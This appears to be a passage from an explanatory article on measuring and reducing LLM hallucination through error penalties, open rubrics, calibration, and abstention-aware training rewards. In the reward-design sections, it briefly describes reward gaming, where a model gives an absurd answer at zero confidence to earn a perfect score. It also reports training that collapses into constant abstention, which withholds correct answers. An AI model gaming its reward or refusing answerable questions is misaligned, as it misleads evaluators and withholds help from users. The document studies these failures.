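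The definition is a reasonable measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong overall. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is 69%. If it then learns the answer to one of the ten questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 71%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

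Scores have risen a great deal since the first results. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the actual improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and the only accuracy that fits both this rate and its score is about 59%, with errors on about 5% of the questions. If both models' answers stayed the same under a different penalty, Fable would lead Carbon only if the penalty were less than about 0.54 points per error. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't among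 the top three, so its accuracy must be below 49%.

According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. The index does not directly apply the penalty for wrong answers.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

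Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error instead of deducting points for wrong answers. In mid-2025, every reported accuracy was below 30% and most models had calibration errors above 70%. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, as explained earlier.

Suppose two models give identical answers to 100 questions, and 30 are right. One gives 90% confidence for each answer, so its calibration error is 60 percentage points. The other gives 30%, so its calibration error is 0. Both have given the user 70 false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications, withholding such answers may be better than showing them with low confidence, particularly when users ignore warnings.

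Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, which matters when applying a threshold rule. A user who wants answers with at least a 75% chance of being right could use the second model's stated confidence to discard all its answers, but the first model's stated confidence would lead them to accept all 70 of its errors. The test doesn't show whether either model would have declined to answer if given the option.

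### Telling the model the rule

Evaluators have usually applied error penalties only when scoring, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the prompt states how errors and abstentions count. For example, the prompt might state that a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there were no penalty, the prompt would instruct the model to make its best guess. OpenAI's preprint argues that under a closed rubric, which gives only the question, no single model is likely to be best for every penalty, because a cautious model does better when penalties are high and a bold one when they are low. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust to it and be best at every penalty.

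Kalai and colleagues also want existing tests such as SWE-bench to use open rubrics, because adding a separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess on the other tests.

They tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions and the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score without and with the check.

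| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows the drop in ordinary accuracy reported earlier. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score. Kalai and colleagues report the same result for penalties of 3 and 9.

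Two details limit how much these results show about open rubrics in particular. First, when the prompt said that there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains in that column come from having a second attempt. Second, at a penalty of 1 the check raised every score even when the prompt did not mention the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the rule made it possible to adapt the check to the penalty, so that it no longer lowered scores when wrong answers carried no penalty.

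Stating the rule also helped models that did not use the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from the instruction to guess, which raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 and cut GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4. Much of that lead had come from a difference in how often the two models guessed.

The models still followed the rule poorly. With one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence.

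The check takes a lot of computation because each question needs two answers and a judgement. Kalai and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and note that more effective and more efficient methods exist. They also used each model's default settings, so the table is more reliable for showing the effect of the check than for comparing companies' models.

### Whether smaller open models follow the threshold

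In a November 2026 preprint, Moon tested whether models that abstain more under an open rubric are applying the rubric's confidence threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated level, and states how much an abstention earns. A second prompt added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

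At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule would never abstain less at a higher threshold. The table shows abstention rates for the 12 versions together and for some of the individual models.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.5 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.9 |
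|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

An average of 93% leaves little room for abstention to rise, which could explain part of the flat result. It doesn't explain why abstention fell when Moon left out the extra line, or why Phi-4 moved only about 3 points although it had plenty of room. Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. At the same threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another 10%. Giving permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

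Moon also checked whether the models were consistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless its confidence in its answer changes. Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40%. Moon doesn't treat these percentages as failure rates, because some of the reversals may be noise and stating a threshold could itself change a model's confidence.

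To test whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A model told 80%, for example, should give its answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an imaginary quiz question without including an actual question or answer. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 with a real question in the prompt, but when Moon did not supply the probability, its decisions about its own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

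These findings are about small models, and larger ones may behave differently. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when it had the probability. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested also adjusted their abstention, but too little. Moon's survey of earlier work suggests the same. In a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, large models abstained more as the threshold rose but did not apply it accurately. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. But another 2026 study, by Wang and colleagues, found that abstention barely changed as the stated penalty rose.

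Moon's analysis plan predates the grading, although the public record of it relies partly on Moon's own files. The tests cover only short factual questions, and the four main models share some training data, so the 12 versions are less independent than their number suggests. These weaknesses can't explain the large difference between 71 points for one line and less than 1 point for the threshold. That difference is good evidence that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model of this kind is following the rule.

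A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was right, used questions with known answers to correct the resulting probability, and had the system give the answer only if the probability was above $t$. This guarantees that the system never answers more questions as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the extra line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% and got 82% of those right, but scored lower overall. At 0.75, the two methods were too close to tell which was better.

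The guarantee covers how often the system answers, not how well it scores. When Moon fitted the probability correction on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the system scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

Fine-tuning on stated thresholds only partly worked. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The tuned model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered about 1%, but more than 93% when Moon also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still answered almost all of them when asked for a short reply.

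### Choosing a penalty

One objection to penalties is that no single penalty suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues respond by proposing to test each model at several stated penalties, so that a hospital could look at the results for a penalty of 9 and a quiz team at the results for 0. According to OpenAI's preprint, the thresholds could even be arbitrary, because the rule isn't unfair to a model that has been told it.

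This gives up the convenience of a single number, unless someone averages over the penalties. There is a principled way to do that. Multiply the penalty scores at threshold $t$ by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. Suppose a model states a confidence $q$, and the evaluator counts it as answering at every threshold below $q$. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

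$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if right,} \qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if wrong.}$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected score is $pq - q^2/2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and Moon notes that they are mixtures of threshold scores. Giving every threshold equal weight still involves a judgement about harm, and a hospital would want to give more weight to the high ones.

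High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in marking. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, and a model gives the true answer to every question. Its score is 0.97 with no penalty, 0.88 with a penalty of 3 and 0.70 with a penalty of 9. A benchmark that is accurate enough for binary scoring may therefore be too unreliable for a strict penalty.

A penalty also makes it important to distinguish errors from abstentions, which accuracy treats the same. Each time a grader confuses the two, it wrongly lowers or raises the model's score by $L$ points. Moon scored OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75 with two definitions of abstention. The score was −0.23 when a language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and −0.54 when a reply counted as one only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". Nearly nine-tenths of the difference came from the definition,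 and the rest came from Moon marking a different version of each answer.

Even a perfect grader would have to mark every reply as right, wrong or abstained. Kalai and colleagues call this division deliberately simple, and would like tests to handle replies such as "I would guess 1816". If the guess is wrong, penalising it like a confident error discourages a useful way of expressing doubt.

### Users who state no threshold

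Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers. A model could do well under open rubrics and still invent facts whenever a prompt doesn't mention scoring. A closed test with penalties suited to each question could also measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious, although assessing the harms would be difficult.

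An evaluator could use both kinds of test, since an open rubric shows whether a model can control its guessing and a closed one shows what it does by default. A company building a medical assistant might control the model's guessing by stating a threshold in instructions that users don't see. Moon's results suggest that this would be unreliable with small open models, and that the company should check whether changing the threshold changes the answers.

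A commercial objection is that people may abandon an assistant that often says "I don't know" for one that always has an answer. How much users would lose depends on the confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. At 0.5, a model with accurate confidence withholds only answers that are more likely wrong than right. At 0.9, it also withholds answers with an 85% chance of being right, which many users would rather have, perhaps with a warning. Developers could use a low threshold for casual questions and a high one for questions about medical doses.

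A model withholds many more right answers if it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. With Moon's extra line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. It had been right on 32% of them when told to guess, so it withheld about 155 right answers to avoid about 328 wrong ones. Users of leading models would probably see far fewer refusals. Judging by its figures, Gemini 4 Carbon abstained or gave only a partial answer on roughly 36% of AA-Omniscience, but Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer. A developer can't infer from these rates how often a model would decline everyday requests, or how many refusals its users would tolerate.

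## Training on rewards that separate wrong answers from abstentions

A scoring penalty affects a model only if someone acts on the scores, for example when choosing which version to release. Developers can influence the model more directly by putting the penalty into the training reward. Researchers have tested two kinds of reward that include it. One gives different amounts for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. The other depends on the confidence the model states, and penalizes errors more when that confidence is high.

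### The group of eight with a penalty of 1

Consider again the eight responses in the GRPO example, of which two were right, five were wrong and one was "I don't know". Suppose that a right answer now earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The mean reward is $(2-5)/8 = -0.375$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.375^2 + 5 \times 0.625^2 + 1 \times 0.375^2}{8}} \approx 0.857.$$

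| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage under binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | +1.375 | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | +0.44 | −0.58 |

The update now makes "I don't know" more likely on this question, because the seven attempts have an average advantage of −0.06. Right answers still gain the most.

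An abstention has a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is negative. With an error penalty of $L$, a group with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers has a negative mean when $R < LW$. This is equivalent to the share of right answers among the attempts being below the correctness threshold, $L/(1+L)$. Here the share is 29% and the threshold is 50%, so the abstention has a positive advantage. If four attempts had been right and three wrong, its advantage would have been negative.

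The penalty affects abstention only if at least one response in the group abstains. If two responses are right and six are wrong, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the same point about its own reward, which deducts the same amount from every attempt, so the deduction cancels out when every response in the group is an attempt. A model that never says "I don't know" therefore has to be prompted or fine-tuned to say it before this kind of reward can reinforce it.

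### When a model stops answering

If a model's success rate is below the threshold on most of its training questions, training on most groups that contain an abstention will reinforce abstaining. Groups of eight abstentions then become common, and these provide no signal. Once the model stops attempting questions, training can't reinforce the correct answers it would sometimes have given. A high penalty makes this more likely because it raises the threshold. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning with an abstention option can end in constant abstention.

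Mohamadi and colleagues saw this happen with Reinforced Hesitation, their name for training with rewards of +1, 0 and $-L$. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which the model must work out which inhabitants of an island always tell the truth and which always lie. The penalty $L$ ranged from 0 to 20. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

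That was a failure of training, because a better policy was available. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that always abstains gets 0.

Abstaining on almost every question can also be sensible. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model on medical exam questions with a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of them. At that penalty, answering scores above 0 on average only if more than 91% of the answers are right, and none of the copies trained with lower penalties was right on more than 87% of the answers it gave. A developer who sees constant abstention therefore needs to check whether a model trained with a lower penalty would score above 0 under the higher one.

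### TruthRL against binary reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards on the open assistants Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, once with the binary reward and once with the +1, 0 and −1 reward. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four tests. The abstention rates are calculated from the other figures.

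| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-value | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama, without documents | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-value | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-value | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen, without documents | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
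| | Three-value | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-value reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the error rate by 29 to 58 points. Before this training, the models abstained on 8% to 16% of the questions. Binary reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four settings, while the three-value reward increased it severalfold.

This is much better evidence about the effect of binary reward than comparisons between finished models, because the copies differed only in the reward. It comes close to the experiment that could settle whether binary reward suppresses abstention, but both models had already been through post-training, and there was no third group trained on a reward unrelated to correctness.

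The abstentions were concentrated on hard questions. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with the three-value reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The copy trained with the binary reward got nearly all the questions in the set wrong.

The habit also carried over to other factual tests, with mixed results. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama's error rate when given documents was 16% under the three-value reward and 74% under binary reward. But its accuracy was 15%, compared with 26% under binary reward, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it would have scored slightly higher by never answering. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, training raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6% and lowered the error rate from 16.3% to 12.7%.

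Supervised fine-tuning transferred far worse. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. The model fine-tuned on these labels abstained on 91% of GSM8K questions and answered only 2.4% correctly, down from 83% before fine-tuning.

They also varied the reward for abstaining, $r$, while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for $r$ set this threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. As $r$ increased, the abstention rate on CRAG with documents rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, the error rate fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and accuracy fell from 58% to 57% to 51%.

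Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest accuracy minus error rate. But that measure also gives 0 for an abstention, so it favours a model trained the same way. If the measure gave half a point for an abstention, the copy trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the copy trained with 0 would score 49.2.

### Reinforced Hesitation at several penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty, which shows how the cost in accuracy grows. These are their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH:

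| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, since it lowered the error rate by 5.2 points and accuracy by only 0.9, though about a quarter of the drop in errors came from fewer responses in an unreadable format, which the researchers counted as wrong. Higher penalties reduced errors much less for each point of accuracy lost. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 2.5 points but lowered accuracy by 19.

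To check whether the abstentions were well chosen, the researchers gave the same problems to the copy trained without a penalty. That copy solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 34% of those that the penalty-1 copy usually declined. It solved 75% of those that the penalty-10 copy declined, so the penalty-10 copy gave up a right answer most of the times it abstained.

Accuracy fell much more where the model knew less. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered 50% of the medical questions correctly. A penalty of 1 reduced its accuracy to 32% and its error rate from 50% to 22%. With a penalty of 5, it attempted only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right.

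This behaviour also transferred to MedQA, a test whose questions describe patients in about ten times as many words. Every copy trained with a penalty between 1 and 5 exceeded the accuracy its threshold required on the questions it attempted. However, the penalty-1 copy's coverage rose from 54% on the original questions to 76% on MedQA, even though the copy trained without a penalty was only slightly more accurate on MedQA. A developer therefore can't assume that the abstention rate will stay the same on a new kind of question.

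Using several copies together can recover much of the lost accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem first to the most cautious copy and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the model abstained. The chain, which stopped before the copy trained without a penalty, got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. It was as accurate as the copy trained without a penalty and made about 40% fewer errors. The developer has to train and store four models for this.

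### Eleven models told about the penalty

If a model adjusted its answers whenever the prompt stated a penalty for wrong ones, a developer would not need to change the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts allowed "I don't know", stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked the model to maximise its expected score.

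On GSM8K, where the models answered 85% to 96% of the problems correctly, they almost never abstained at any penalty. With a penalty of 100, even a model that got 96% right and the rest wrong would lose about 3 points per problem on average. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 MedQA questions, although the prompt listed "I don't know" as option E. In one response to a GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that abstaining was the safest choice, then gave a wrong number.

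GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2% to 11%. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that favours any answer over none. That conclusion is too strong for GPQA. The later models that Kalai and colleagues tested also mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough.

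Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has also worked poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single copy on MATH with a penalty that varied by problem and was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with a stated threshold left a model's decisions insensitive to that threshold.

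### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a model states its confidence in each answer, users can choose how confident it must be before they accept the answer. The reward must then be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model's expected reward is highest when it reports its actual confidence. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

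Using this score alone as the reward would have a serious flaw. A model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this by subtracting the Brier score from the binary reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

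$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer certain to be wrong would earn at most 0.

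This reward is closely related to the error penalty. It equals $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is twice the earlier score averaged over all thresholds. Rewarding confidence this way therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it cannot replace the Brier score here. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% then has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Giving correctness more weight helps in this case, but no fixed weight removes the problem for every value of $p$, because the logarithm has no lower limit.

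The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
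|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy by about 1 point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other tests. The model's calibration was excellent on the kind of question it had trained on. On the other tests, its calibration was much better than after training with binary reward, but its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

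The prompt also asked the model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, but this explains little of the improvement. When the copy trained with binary reward was asked to do the same, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the copy trained with the confidence reward still had an error of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

Training on mathematics produced a similar pattern. Calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after binary reward, and accuracy was almost equal. On other subjects, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than after binary reward. The researchers also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

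A model that states low confidence still gives an answer, so producing abstentions requires a threshold below which answers are withheld. Mohamadi and colleagues applied thresholds to a confidence-trained model on MATH and compared it with their own five copies, each trained for a different penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the two methods performed similarly. With a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to 3% of questions, but the copy trained for that penalty answered 63% correctly, compared with 43% for the confidence-trained model. The confidence-trained model's results were almost identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between them. The comparison favours training a separate model when wrong answers are heavily penalised, although it compared one model with five, and the team that ran it had designed the winning method.

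### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, the usual penalty rule on a different scale. The researchers tested thresholds $t$ of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in reinforcement learning.

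The researchers tried four variants of reinforcement learning, each with three random seeds. The simpler filter worked the same way as Moon's, and they used 500 questions with known answers to correct its probabilities. For the other filter, which they call a selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The table gives results averaged over the two thresholds, with the score per question on the scale above.

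| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong among attempted | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

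On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors among its answers. Its advantage was clear in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning results varied so much between seeds that the researchers could not show that any of their changes to the training helped.

The selector also answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, about 41% at a threshold of 65% and 21% at 85%. The same increase in the stated threshold lowered the coverage of the best reinforcement-learning variant by only 2 percentage points. Coverage changed just as much for a control variant trained with a fixed penalty, so there is no sign that varying the penalty during training taught the model to follow it.

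These results don't show that filtering is better in general. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, and TruthRL used a different training set-up and a language model to check answers. Exact matching also marked many valid answers wrong. A person reviewed 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of case, and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were right. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after these corrections.

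An earlier experiment by the same team provides stronger evidence against binary reward than for any particular replacement. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, Qwen3-14B scored 0.03 on TriviaQA after training with a penalty and −0.13 after training with binary reward. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the scores were −0.04 and −0.35. But the penalty-trained model was not clearly better than the original model with a simple filter.

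No method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open in the later comparison. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.79, but 46% of the answers it showed at the 65% threshold were wrong. It needed that share to be at most 35% to break even. The researchers had corrected its probabilities on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions. Moon's filter failed in a similar way when it moved from TriviaQA to more obscure questions. A developer who relies on a filter would need labelled examples of the questions its users ask.

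### Larger models and commercial use

The main training results come from models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the loss of accuracy may differ for larger ones. The contrast between MATH and the medical questions suggests that a model that is more accurate to begin with loses fewer right answers at a given penalty, and it would also have fewer errors to remove.

Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions behind leading reasoning models are undocumented, and cite OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the TruthRL researchers work at Meta, but their paper is not evidence of how Meta trains its assistants. Outsiders also can't infer the reward from a model's behaviour, because fine-tuning, preference training or a filter could also make an assistant say "I don't know" more often.
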